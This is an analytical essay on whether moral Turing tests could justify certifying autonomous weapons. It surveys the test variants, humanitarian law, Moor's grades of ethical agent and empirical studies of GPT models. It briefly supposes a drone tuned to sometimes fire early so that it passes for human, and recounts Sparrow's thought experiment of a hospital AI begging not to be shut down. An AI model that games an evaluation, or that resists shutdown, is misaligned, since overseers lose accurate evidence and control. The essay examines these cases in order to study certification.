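# Moral Turing Tests as Certification of Autonomous Weapons

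## What would a moral test for an autonomous weapon have to show?

In a moral Turing test (MTT), judges see a machine's moral decisions, or the reasons it gave for them, alongside those of a human. The machine passes if the judges cannot tell which is which. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone that searches an area and fires on what it finds is autonomous in this sense, but one that a pilot steers and fires by remote control is not, because the pilot picks the target.

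Certifying a system means formally finding, based on evidence, that it is fit for a stated use under stated conditions. Whether passing a moral Turing test would be a good reason to certify a weapon to kill people depends on what a pass would prove, and people could interpret a pass in several different ways.

### From the imitation game to a moral test

The test is named after the mathematician Alan Turing, who considered the question "Can machines think?" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) and found it too vague to answer. He thought that relying on the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll, so he replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman, and tries to work out which is which while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the question becomes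 whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. In the version most people know today, as Diane Proudfoot explains in *The Turing Test* (2024), the hidden players are a computer and a human, and the interrogator has to identify the computer. Turing thought that doing well in the game was enough to show that a machine thinks, but he was not defining thinking, because a machine could think and still do badly.

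A moral Turing test also compares a machine with a human, but on morality. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) describes one form, which Colin Allen had worked out earlier with Gary Varner and Jason Zinser. An interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of real, morally significant actions, one performed by a human and the other by a machine, with nothing to indicate which is which. The machine fails if the interrogator identifies it more often than would be expected by chance. In other forms, judges discuss morality with the machine or say which of the two agents acted less morally.

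Humans are a natural benchmark for thinking, since they are the clearest case of it we have, but they are a much less reliable benchmark for behaving well. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the hidden player takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and gets the sum wrong by a hundred. Mistakes like that would help a machine pass for human, and so would moral mistakes. Allen and colleagues note that being indistinguishable from humans might be too low a standard for a machine.

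The stakes are also higher than in Turing's game, where an interrogator who mistakes a computer for a person only loses the game. A certifier who mistakes a bad weapon for a good one allows it to be deployed over people's homes.

### The drone and the convoy

In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues describe an armed drone on a fixed flight path. Its orders allow it to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys of enemy vehicles and enemy tanks, but only inside "kill zones" that its commanders marked out beforehand. In the second zone, it correctly identifies an enemy convoy. A regional hospital stands a short distance to the west, an apartment building that may be full of people is to the north, and a lone taxi is parked directly to the south. The software that controls the drone now tries to attack.

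International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, has three rules that bear directly on what should happen next.

Distinction means that attackers must tell soldiers and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at the military ones. They also may not attack soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. The convoy is a lawful target, but the hospital, the apartments and the taxi are not. The convoy's status could change if one of its trucks turned out to be carrying the wounded.

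Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Arkin and colleagues state the rule more loosely, as using no more force than the objective requires. An attack can meet their version and still be disproportionate. One small missile may be the least force that would stop the convoy, but firing it may be unlawful if it would wreck a hospital ward to stop two supply trucks.

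Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, as far as circumstances allow: checking the target, choosing the weapon and timing with civilians in mind, giving a warning where possible, and calling off the attack if it turns out to be a mistake. The obvious precaution here is to wait until the convoy has passed the hospital, but by then it may also have left the kill zone. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges the states that have joined it to take all feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm, so Arkin and colleagues slightly understate the law when they treat a deliberate effort to reduce civilian deaths as going beyond it.

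Distinction depends largely on whether the drone identifies people and objects correctly, which testers can check against what was really on the ground. But no formula determines how much risk to a hospital is acceptable to destroy a given number of supply trucks, and sensible officers will disagree. As Allen and colleagues point out, engineers are very good at building systems for well-specified tasks, but moral behaviour has no clear specification. A moral Turing test is attractive mainly because comparing the machine with people seems like the next best option when nobody can write down the right answer.

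### Four grades of ethical machine

The philosopher James Moor sorts agents into four grades in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), and these grades are useful for specifying how much morality a drone would need for certification.

The lowest category is the ethical-impact agent, anything whose actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. A military example is a land mine, which goes off under soldiers and children alike.

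An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety. Moor mentions cash machines that check the balance before paying out, and cockpit devices that warn pilots when they are near the ground. A drone whose software locks its weapons outside the kill zone is also an implicit ethical agent. The lock is useful, but it guards only against harms its designers foresaw, and it would not stop the drone from firing on a hospital inside the zone.

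An explicit ethical agent can identify the ethically relevant information in many kinds of situation and reach a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Matthias Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, imagines a robotic military transport carrying wounded people that gets a call from soldiers missing behind enemy lines. Going back could save the soldiers but could also kill the passengers. Even a detour to find out how strong the enemy is would put the wounded at risk. A vehicle that could weigh these considerations sensibly, and do the same in other unusual situations, would be an explicit ethical agent.

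A full ethical agent makes and justifies moral judgments as a typical adult human does. It also has consciousness, free will, and intentionality (having thoughts that are about something), which Moor calls metaphysical features. The officer who would otherwise decide on the strike is a full ethical agent.

The certifier would have to claim that the drone is an explicit agent. An implicit agent would not be enough, because the drone will meet arrangements of hospitals, taxis and trucks that its designers did not list. One would be enough for some weapons, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles far out at sea, but those need only ordinary engineering tests. The certifier does not need to claim that the drone is conscious. Moor also favours explicit agents, because he considers full agents too high an aim for now and implicit ones too low. He cites the growing use of armed drones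 around civilians as a reason to take robot ethics seriously.

However, Moor grants in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree, and that an explicit agent need only act as if it had general principles. A long enough list of built-in reflexes starts to look like judgment. So a certificate would have to state the range of situations in which the drone's judgment is good enough, rather than rely on either label.

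Today's machines are also hard to place. Maciej Czyszczoń, in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* (2025), puts most AI now in use, from self-driving cars to content filters, in the implicit grade. That grade seems right for those systems but too low for the best language models. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that when frontier models wrote marking schemes for the analysis of moral cases, they captured 83 to 89% of the considerations in human-written schemes. Writing a marking scheme is far removed from operating a drone, but Moor's description of explicit ethical robots as futuristic is now dated.

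### Conduct, competence and agency

Passing the test could be offered as proof that the weapon behaves acceptably, that it judges competently, or that it is a moral agent. These three claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

Acceptable conduct is the most modest thing a test could have to show. Allen and colleagues put off the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical and describe the engineering task as getting machines to act as if they were moral agents. To certify the drone's conduct, testers would need a record of what it did, including whether it held its fire near the hospital, in how many runs, in what weather and with which sensors failing. Arkin and colleagues plan to gather a similar record by simulating many variants of a single mission and scoring the weapon's behaviour in each, as part of working out its readiness level.

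What a drone says about ethics is poor evidence of how it will act. Players in Turing's game could brag about their strength or heroism as much as they liked because the interrogator could not demand a practical demonstration, but a weapons tester has to demand one. In *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* (2023), Thomas and Hussain criticize the moral Turing test for measuring conversation when morality is mainly about action. According to *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, how well a current language model understands moral concepts does not predict how well its behaviour conforms to them.

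Moral competence is the ability to recognise what matters morally in a situation and to decide accordingly across varied cases. A drone could have a perfect test record without it. Suppose every hospital in the trials had a red cross on its roof, and the drone had learned to avoid red crosses. It would pass every trial, then fire next to the first hospital without a cross. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) draws on work by Haas and colleagues that separates moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, from the capacity to produce them for the right reasons. Tests that examine only outputs face what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without a stable capacity for it.

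Why a drone spares a hospital matters even to someone who cares only about results, because nobody can test the drone on every hospital. The University of Alabama at Birmingham quotes a 2026 paper in *Nature*, by its philosopher Joshua May with researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, as arguing that showing competence is likely to be the best evidence of reliable moral performance at scale. Competence therefore gives people a reason to expect good conduct in cases they never tested.

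To establish competence, testers have to examine how the machine reached its verdict. Moor suggests either comparing the machine's decisions with those of humans or asking it to justify them. He prefers asking for justifications, since humans often disagree about the decisions themselves. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) scores how well a model identifies the morally relevant features of a case, weights them and combines them into a judgment, with ethicists as the baseline. For the drone, this would mean detecting the hospital, giving it more weight than the taxi, and reaching a decision that fits. A good judge would also identify missing information, such as whether anyone is in the taxi.

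Noticing what matters morally may be the hardest part to test. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) treats this ability as the foundation of moral competence, and objects that tidy written vignettes do not test it because their writers have already picked out the relevant details. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethics of language models. Only one gave the model a raw stream of information to sort through, and only five used anything other than text. A drone gets only raw streams, such as video with no caption to identify a building full of families.

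Showing that a weapon is a moral agent would take a different kind of evidence. *When is any agent a moral agent?* ties moral agency to whether others can appropriately hold the agent responsible for what it does, and rejects the moral Turing test as a litmus test for it. No number of well-judged strikes would establish moral agency. The evidence would have to include an argument about what responsibility requires and some reason to think the machine meets those requirements. Moor needs neither, because people can repair or reprogram a robot that is not a full ethical agent if it goes wrong. That is a sensible way to treat a faulty drone, but it leaves open who is responsible for the deaths it causes.

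Some writers use "moral competence" to include agency. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a strong sense of the term that applies only to agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current language models lack this kind of competence. A behavioural test could at most measure competence in the weaker sense, the capacity to weigh the relevant considerations and judge appropriately.

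### From a pass to permission to kill

Given these distinctions, we can write out the argument that a defender of certification needs. It has more steps than one might expect.

1. Judges compared the weapon's moral decisions, or its justifications for them, with those of humans, and the weapon passed.
2. The pass is evidence that the weapon judges competently, and not just that it imitates people well.
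3. Competent judgment and good conduct are all the morality that a killing machine needs. It does not have to be a moral agent.
4. The humans in the comparison set a high enough standard.
5. The test covered enough cases, close enough to real missions, for the result to hold in combat.
6. No other method of testing would have turned up a disqualifying fault that the judges missed.
7. Law and military policy allow commanders to field a weapon on this evidence.
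8. Killing is a decision that people may hand over to a machine at all.

If all eight hold, the weapon may select and kill people, in the use and under the conditions that the certificate states.

Critics object to different steps. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Against the moral Turing test* (2016), think the test is insufficient and prefer verification, which means checking that a system's decision process is transparent and reliably produces the required behaviour. A defender of the test who gives up on showing competence can rely on conduct alone, but will then need much more testing, because each good strike is evidence only about very similar strikes.

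No test result can supply the last premise. Moor says that besides judging a decision-maker's competence, we have to ask whether it is appropriate to use that decision-maker in the situation. A robot might be perfectly competent to choose what a woman eats for dinner, but she would still be right to want to choose for herself. He allows for exceptions where humans are too biased or incompetent, such as the relief effort after Hurricane Katrina, which a machine might have run better and more fairly. One can say much the same about frightened and exhausted soldiers. Moor's relief robot would have to decide whom to help first, so lives would depend on its choices too. But it would never pick out a person to kill, and anyone arguing for the drone has to explain why that difference does not matter.

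## How do the different moral Turing tests work?

What it means for a weapon to pass a moral Turing test depends on which version it took. The versions differ in who judges, what the judges see, what they have to decide, and how badly a machine can behave and still pass.

Most moral Turing tests go back to one paper, *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*, by Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser (2000). In the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen recalls that a leading AI researcher had listed making machines behave ethically among the topics where philosophers could help. Allen mostly worked on animal minds, so he recruited Varner, an ethicist. He also says he worries less about whether machines "really" make decisions than about whether they can weigh the factors that matter. The tests reflect this attitude, since they rely only on what an observer can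 learn about a machine's words and actions.

### Three tests from one paper

The simplest version is Turing's game with the conversation restricted to morality. If interrogators do no better than chance at picking out the machine, it passes and counts as a moral agent by this criterion.

Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed this test as a way around disagreements about ethical standards. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their consequences, and a Kantian, who judges them by the principles behind them, would specify a moral machine very differently. But both could run this test, because the interrogator only has to guess which participant is the machine, and whether the guess is right is a matter of fact.

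The people who proposed the conversational test admit that it puts a lot of weight on being able to explain oneself. A Kantian might not mind, since Kant thought that a good agent has to reason its way to the right action. But John Stuart Mill, the utilitarian, held that an action can be right whatever the agent's motive was, and many people regard young children and even dogs as moral agents of a sort, though neither can explain their actions well. The problem is worse for weapons, because a drone that always held its fire near hospitals but couldn't discuss ethics would fail, while a chatbot that had never controlled anything could pass. A machine could also fail for reasons that have little to do with morality, such as writing too fluently or defending an unpopular opinion.

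Their second version, the paired-description test, therefore uses actions instead of conversation. The interrogator reads anonymous accounts of what a human and a machine did, and still has to pick out the machine. For the drone and the convoy, the agent in one description might follow the trucks for six minutes and fire once they are well past the hospital. In the other, the agent might fire immediately with a small missile and blow out the hospital's windows.

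But suppose the drone always waits for the trucks to pass the hospital, while human pilots sometimes wait and sometimes fire early because they are tired or afraid of losing the target. After a few dozen pairs, an attentive interrogator will notice that the patient agent is always the machine. The drone then fails the test because it is more careful than people. Its engineers could help it pass by making it fire early every so often, which a certifier should not reward.

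Allen, Varner and Zinser themselves pointed out that distinguishability is the wrong criterion, because a machine might be recognisable by consistently acting better than a human would in the same situation. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) later found something similar with written moral judgments. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, they report that people rated GPT-4's answers above human ones on most measures and could also tell which were the machine's.

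Their solution was the comparative moral Turing test (cMTT). The judges read the same kind of paired descriptions, but say whether one agent acted less morally than the other. The machine passes if they do not judge it the less moral agent, so being recognisably better than the human no longer counts against it.

The judges also don't need to know that a machine is involved. Aharoni and colleagues had people compare the quality of the answers in each pair before telling them that a computer had written one of the two. This kept people's opinions about computers out of their ratings. The same precaution would be essential for a weapon, because a judge who finds killer robots repellent might mark down any action that looked robotic, and an enthusiast might mark it up.

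However, the comparative test loses part of the conversational test's appeal, because judges need a moral standard to decide which of two actions was less moral. Suppose the drone destroys the convoy and kills two civilians, while the human pilot lets the convoy go and its supplies sustain an enemy attack for another day. A utilitarian judge and a Kantian judge may well disagree about which was worse. The result therefore depends partly on who the judges are, and the test runs into the moral disagreement its inventors hoped to avoid.

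Allen thinks there is less disagreement in practical ethics than reading philosophers would suggest, because philosophers are drawn to hard cases. Utilitarians, Kantians, Christians and Buddhists can all agree that it is wrong to stab the stranger in the next seat on the train. This gives us good reason to expect judges to agree when a drone shoots a man with his hands up, but much less reason to expect them to agree about the convoy.

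The inventors also admit that the comparative test may set too low a standard. Because it totals the machine's performance over many cases, a machine can pass even if some of its actions are wrong and worse than the human's, as long as it does no worse on balance. The test also compares the machine with fallible humans, but people tend to be less forgiving of a machine's calculated decision to harm someone than of another person's, and might reasonably want the machine to do better than humans.

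Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test*, interpret the comparative moral Turing test (cMTT) as a way to find out which agent is "unfailingly more moral" across a set of situations. This is a much harder test than the one Allen, Varner and Zinser described under the same name. A certificate for a drone that had passed the cMTT would therefore need to specify which version was used.

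### Agreement with ethicists

Another way to raise the standard is to compare the machine with better humans. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, did this with their ethical Turing test, which they say Allen, Varner and Zinser inspired. An ethicist and a machine face the same dilemmas, and each picks the action that seems ethically preferable. The machine passes if a "significant number" of its answers match the ethicist's, and nobody has to guess which one is the machine.

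Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, used the test on software that derives ethical principles from examples, including principles for when a car should take control from its driver. An ethicist gives the software a case, lists the duties at stake, and scores each possible action on each duty, with positive numbers for satisfying the duty and negative numbers for violating it. Suppose the driver is weaving in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores +1 for staying in the lane and −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy, while leaving the driver alone scores −1 and +1. Subtracting the second action's scores from the first's gives +2 for staying in the lane and −2 for autonomy, and the ethicist says the car should take control.

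From several cases like this, the software works out a set of minimum differences that every preferred action meets and no rejected action does. After six driving cases, one clause of the resulting principle favoured the action that did better on the speed limit, as long as it was not much worse at preventing harm to people. The car would therefore take over from an ordinary speeding driver but not from someone rushing a passenger to hospital, because in that case the difference on preventing harm is −2 and the clause requires at least −1.

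To test the software, the Andersons put 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists. The questions covered reminding patients to take medication, deciding whether to challenge a patient who refuses treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 88% of the ethicists' answers (123 of 140) matched the software's, and there was no dilemma on which most of the ethicists disagreed with the software.

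This result is less impressive than it sounds. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the software on all 28 questions. Without that person, the figure is 95 out of 112, or about 85%. Also, about 60% of the questions were cases that the software had used to derive its principles, which fit those cases by design. On those questions, the test measured whether other ethicists agreed with the answers that had gone into the software, which is useful to know but is little evidence of how the software handles a new case.

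The Andersons also did not specify how many matches would be significant. Each GenEth dilemma has two possible actions, so flipping a coin would match an ethicist about half the time. The pass mark has to be somewhere between 50% and 100%, and for a weapon, the certifier should choose it before seeing the results.

*Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview with the couple, explains the reason for using ethicists. Susan Leigh Anderson argues that humans "are not ideal beings" and that designers can do better than copy their behaviour. Michael Anderson thinks that most people's intuitive approach to ethical decisions is full of partiality and inconsistency, and that specialists are more likely to see all the factors involved. If they are right, matching ethicists is a higher standard than matching whoever happens to be in the comparison group.

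But scoring by agreement brings back a version of the problem that led to the comparative test. A machine that noticed something all five ethicists had overlooked would lose marks for it. The test can show that a machine comes close to its examiners, but not that it is better than they are.

The Andersons also hold that a machine should not make decisions where ethicists disagree about what is right. The most contested part of their test concerned patients who refuse treatment. A drone built on this principle could learn never to fire on a surrendering soldier, but it would have to let a human decide whether to strike a convoy beside a hospital. This rules out many of the decisions people want an autonomous weapon to make.

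For years the couple went further and opposed letting machines act autonomously wherever lives were at stake. Susan Leigh Anderson now makes an exception for driverless cars, because she thinks they would clearly cause less harm than human drivers, and because people would set the cars' rules in advance and remain accountable for them. Someone defending the drone could try the same argument, but would first have to show that the drone reduces harm. The comparison is also awkward because a car kills people only when something has gone wrong, whereas the drone can kill when it works as intended.

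### The Turing Triage Test

Unlike the moral Turing tests, the philosopher Robert Sparrow's Turing Triage Test concerns when a machine would have moral standing, meaning that people would have an obligation to respect its interests. Sparrow first published the test in 2004. *Can machines be people?* (Sparrow, 2012) restates it and defends it as a way of thinking about what it would take for a machine to be a person.

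In the scenario, a hospital has an artificial intelligence that helps diagnose patients and can easily pass the ordinary Turing test. A fire cuts the power, and soon there will be only enough left for one of the two patients on life support. The senior medical officer has to choose which of them will live. Later, the AI's battery starts to fail, and it draws on the remaining power, which endangers the surviving patient. The officer can save the patient by switching the AI off, but this will permanently destroy it, and it is begging to be allowed to continue.

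The machine passes if the second choice is a moral dilemma about as difficult as the first. The officer must be torn, not just hesitant, and have good grounds for choosing either way. It must also make sense for the decision to haunt the officer afterwards.

Sparrow adds that the officer must be a reasonable person, because a sufficiently deranged officer could pass a machine today. Even sane people are easy to fool about what machines can do, at least for a while. He compares this to the people who looked through weak telescopes and reported canals on Mars. How reliable an observation is depends on the observer. The same warning applies to the comparative test, where the judges' impressions are the only data.

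But if a machine passes only when it is reasonable to care about its "death", one has to know whether it has moral standing before one can say whether it passed. Sparrow accepts this. He considers issuing certificates of moral personality to machines that pass, but concludes that the test works better as a thought experiment. It shows that people who call a machine a person commit themselves to the view that it could sometimes be reasonable to let a human die to save the machine. He doubts that any machine will ever pass, because he thinks machines could never have the expressive bodies that make such a dilemma possible.

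Something can have moral standing without being able to make moral judgments, as an unconscious patient on life support does. A drone might also judge every strike superbly but have no moral standing, so its owners could scrap it without wronging it. Passing the triage test would therefore be no evidence that a drone is fit to select targets. It would also undermine a main reason for having the drone. Sparrow points out that sending robots into battle in place of soldiers is progress only as long as the robots matter less than the soldiers. If the robots became persons, commanders would have to protect them as carefully as they protect their troops.

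Sparrow does think moral agency connects the two. To be a moral agent, a machine has to be responsible for what it does. He argues that it can be responsible only if people can punish it, and that punishment makes sense only if an unjust punishment would wrong the machine. A thing without moral standing cannot be wronged, so on his view there will be no genuinely moral machines until machines can pass the triage test. Johansson (2010) takes almost the opposite position in *The Functional Morality of Robots*. She argues that people decide whether other humans are moral agents by watching what they do and listening to their reasons, and that a robot which passes a moral Turing test on the same terms should be held responsible for its actions.

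Their disagreement depends on whether responsibility requires someone who can be punished. Anyone who wants to blame the drone for a massacre has to settle that question, but a certifier who claims only that the drone behaves well or judges competently does not.

### Words and actions

All the tests that could bear on certification have a more practical difficulty, because judges normally work from text but need to know how a system behaves.

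Thomas and Hussain base their criticism on the difference between attributing morality and acting morally. Someone can correctly say that it is good of one man to help another, but never help anyone. The conversational test measures only the first ability, so their objection to it succeeds. The ethical Turing test has the same weakness, because choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question about search and rescue is different from rescuing someone.

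They go too far when they extend the objection to the paired-description test on the grounds that a description of an action is not the action. In that test, the judge does the attributing. The machine's part was to act, and the descriptions report what it did. Courts work in much the same way, since jurors hardly ever see the crime and still judge what the defendant did from accounts of it.

The remaining objection is that the descriptions may be inaccurate or incomplete. For example, the drone might misidentify an ambulance as a supply truck and destroy it. If the testers write their description from the drone's own log, the judges will read that it destroyed a supply truck, and they may well approve. The description has to come from people who independently established what was on the road.

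Removing clues to who acted can also remove conduct that the judges should assess. To hide the machine, an editor would have to cut that it decided in a fifth of a second and that the human pilot radioed a commander for advice. But whether an agent stopped to ask for advice may be one of the things a judge should consider. This is less of a problem in the comparative test, which needs less disguise because nobody has to identify the machine, although the judges' prejudices are still a reason for some.

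Fair pairs are also hard to find, because no two real missions are the same. If the human had the harder one, the machine may look better than it is. Simulation helps, because testers can put a human and a machine through an identical situation and record what each does. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* describes a small artificial environment in which a program learns to trade off making money against dealing fairly. The program's behavior matters there, whatever it might say about fairness. A much more detailed simulation of a mission could test a drone's behavior in the same way.

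Even then, the pass would apply only to the kinds of situation in the simulation. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm argue that nobody can be certain a moral decision is right without a complete description of the situation and the relevant rules, which nobody ever has. Engineers therefore have to build for a restricted domain, and there will probably always be a special case outside it in which the machine fails.

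### How to score a hundred cases

Suppose that testers have dealt with all of this. They run a drone and a human pilot through 100 identical simulated missions, and for each mission a panel compares accurate descriptions of what the two did. The panel rates the drone's conduct as better in 30 missions, equal in 50 and worse in 20. In one of those 20, the drone fired on a surrendering soldier.

Whether the drone passes depends on the scoring rule.

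| Rule | What decides it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average: the drone must not be worse overall | Better in 30 pairs, worse in 20 | Pass |
| No pair may be worse | Worse in 20 pairs | Fail |
| Any grave wrong is a veto | Fired on a surrendering soldier | Fail |

The average rule is the natural reading of the comparative test as Allen, Varner and Zinser first describe it. Under this rule, the drone passes because it has ten more wins than losses. The problem is that every loss counts the same, so shooting the surrendering soldier counts no more than giving a warning slightly later than the pilot did. If the drone had shot a surrendering soldier in all 20 of the pairs it lost, it would still pass by 30 to 20.

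The drone's lead could also be due to chance. It won 30 of the 50 pairs that weren't ties, and if the drone and the pilot were equally good, the drone would win at least that many about one time in ten. So the result gives no sign that the drone is worse than the pilot, but it doesn't establish that the drone is better.

One repair is to give grave wrongs more weight. If each ordinary win or loss counts for one point and the shooting counts for *w*, the drone's total is 30 − 19 − *w*, or 11 − *w*, so it comes out ahead as long as *w* is less than 11. Somebody then has to decide whether killing a man who has surrendered is worse than eleven small improvements in judgment, and it is hard to imagine an official signing a document that states the weight.

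Allen, Varner and Zinser suggest tightening the test differently, by requiring that judges not rate the machine worse in any pair. The drone fails this rule badly, and would have failed it even without the shooting, but practically any human would fail it too. Imagine a second pilot who is just as good as the first, but whom the panel would rate worse in 20% of pairs simply because the two make different choices. If the pairs are independent, this pilot's chance of losing none of 100 is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about two in ten billion. Even with a 1% chance of losing each pair, the pilot would pass only about 37% of the time. A literal requirement to be unfailingly more moral would be harder still to meet, because the 50 ties would also count against the drone.

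Under a veto on grave wrongs, the drone fails only because of the shooting. The other 19 losses wouldn't disqualify it if its overall score was good enough. This seems closer to how people judge soldiers. An officer can keep the job despite being a little slower than a colleague to issue warnings, but not after shooting prisoners.

The veto also covers wrongs that the pilot and the drone both commit. If both fired on a surrendering soldier, the panel would rate them equal, and neither the average rule nor the ban on worse pairs would count the shooting against the drone. Some of the 50 ties may be cases like this. To apply the veto properly, testers would have to check all 100 of the drone's missions against a fixed standard, including the 30 that it won.

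Someone then has to write the standard down, which the moral Turing test was supposed to make unnecessary. This is fairly easy for the worst acts, because the rule of distinction already forbids them and hardly anyone would defend a drone that broke it on purpose. The rule of proportionality doesn't list forbidden acts, so for the convoy the certifier would still have to compare the drone with people.

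## How have AI systems done when people judge their moral decisions?

Aharoni and colleagues were, as far as they could tell, the first to systematically run either the original moral Turing test or the comparative one. In their experiment and later ones, people compared language models' answers with those of undergraduates, members of the public and a newspaper's ethics columnist, and usually rated the models about as highly as the humans or higher. But participants mostly read short texts, so the results are about what machines write rather than the actions a weapon would have to take.

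### GPT-4 against undergraduates

Aharoni and colleagues asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain why ten acts were or weren't wrong. Half were moral transgressions, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and half only broke social conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Trained raters picked the best student answer for each act. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers kept its first answer to each.

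They then showed the ten pairs of answers to a sample of US adults chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. The abstract lists 299 people, but the analysis covers 286. Participants compared the answers in each pair on ten qualities. They weren't told that a computer had written one of the answers, and only seven guessed it. They preferred GPT-4's answers on seven of the ten qualities, including virtue, fairness and trustworthiness. There was no clear difference in how biased, emotional or compassionate the answers seemed.

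GPT-4's lead over the human was largest on intelligence, a quality that has little to do with morality. Across ten pairs, the median participant picked GPT-4 as more intelligent three more times than the human, but as more virtuous only one more time.

The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. The median participant got seven out of ten right, and 80% were right more than half the time.

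GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test, because the judges didn't rate it worse than the humans, and failed the original test, because they could tell which answers were GPT-4's. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the judges may have recognized GPT-4's answers by their higher quality. But when asked how the answers differed, the judges most often ticked word choice and length, at 70% each, and GPT-4's answers were longer, averaging 405 characters to the students' 324. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the moral ratings themselves to style.

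Style could easily matter a lot here, because both answers in a pair could reach the same verdict. In the robbery pair, the student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man to feed his addiction, and GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. Readers don't have to decide whether armed robbery is wrong, so they can compare only how well each answer explains why it is, whereas the drone's main task is to get the verdict right.

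The human answers were the best of 68, which makes GPT-4's result more impressive. But they were each a few sentences long and written by beginners in philosophy. The experiment also used only one answer from GPT-4 per act, although a language model often gives different answers to the same question.

### Dilemmas that divide people

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri used harder cases in *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) and published a fuller account as *A moral Turing test* (2026). Their 60 scenarios included dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. In an "impersonal" dilemma, someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In a "personal" one, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Thirty people and two OpenAI GPT-3.5 models, davinci-002 and the newer davinci-003, answered yes or no to each scenario and gave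 a reason.

Another 230 people then judged the answers. They guessed whether a human or a machine had written each one, with a small bonus for every correct guess, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the reason. They identified the source 64% of the time when the machine was davinci-002 and 71% when it was the newer davinci-003, so both models failed the original test.

The judges agreed more with humans on questions with no moral stakes, about equally with both on impersonal dilemmas, and more with the models on personal ones. The last result was statistically significant only for davinci-003. So the study doesn't show a general preference for the models' judgments, although people sometimes cite it as if it did.

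Garcia and colleagues suggest that people may value deliberate reasoning in the most difficult cases. Another possible explanation is that Davinci-003 gave the popular answer more consistently than people did. Most people reject the sacrifice in personal dilemmas, and Davinci-003 was even less willing to endorse it. Suppose that 80% of people would refuse to push the man and 20% would push him. A randomly chosen judge would agree with a randomly chosen person's verdict 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but would agree 80% of the time with a machine that always refuses. The machine would get more agreement even if its reasons were no better than anyone else's.

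Models do seem to exaggerate majority views in this way. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work that gave language models cases from the Moral Machine, a huge online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. The larger models agreed closely with people's overall preferences, but they applied those preferences almost without exception, while people's answers were more mixed. If 60% of officers would fire on the convoy near the hospital and 40% would wait, a drone that exaggerated in the same way would fire every time. Most of a panel of those officers would approve, even though their disagreement was a sign that the case was doubtful.

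Garcia and colleagues also tried to make davinci-002's answers look human by having GPT-3.5 shorten them, add typing mistakes and imitate human examples. People then found the answers harder to identify, though they still did better than chance. The typing mistakes brought the model closer to passing the original test without improving its moral judgment.

Finally, people agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, whoever had really written them. Prejudice against machines could explain this, but the disagreement may have come first. The researchers never told anyone who had written an answer, so somebody who disliked an answer that coldly counted lives might have guessed for that reason that a machine wrote it. To find out whether the belief itself changes people's judgments, researchers have to control what they tell people about who wrote each answer.

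### GPT-4 against The Ethicist

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, made this comparison with a much stronger human adviser, Kwame Anthony Appiah. Appiah, a professor of philosophy and law at New York University, answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. The researchers had GPT-4 answer twenty of these questions too, giving it one of Appiah's replies as a model for the style.

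Their main experiment randomly assigned 642 participants to three groups. One group read both pieces of advice without knowing who had written them, and found GPT-4's more useful 53.7% of the time. A second group was told who had written each piece, and chose GPT-4's 46.8% of the time. Only the labels differed between these two groups, so knowing that a machine had written the advice lowered the preference for it by about seven percentage points.

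The effect was small, but it turned a narrow lead into a narrow deficit. A drone whose decisions are about as good as a human pilot's could be rated slightly better or slightly worse than the pilot, depending on whether the panel knows which decisions are the drone's.

The third group saw only the questions and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI 27.4% of the time. Their answers may differ from the other groups' partly because people overcome much of their distrust once they see what the AI can do. Meincke and colleagues point out that they asked this group which source it would prefer and the others which advice was more useful, so some of the difference may also come from the wording.

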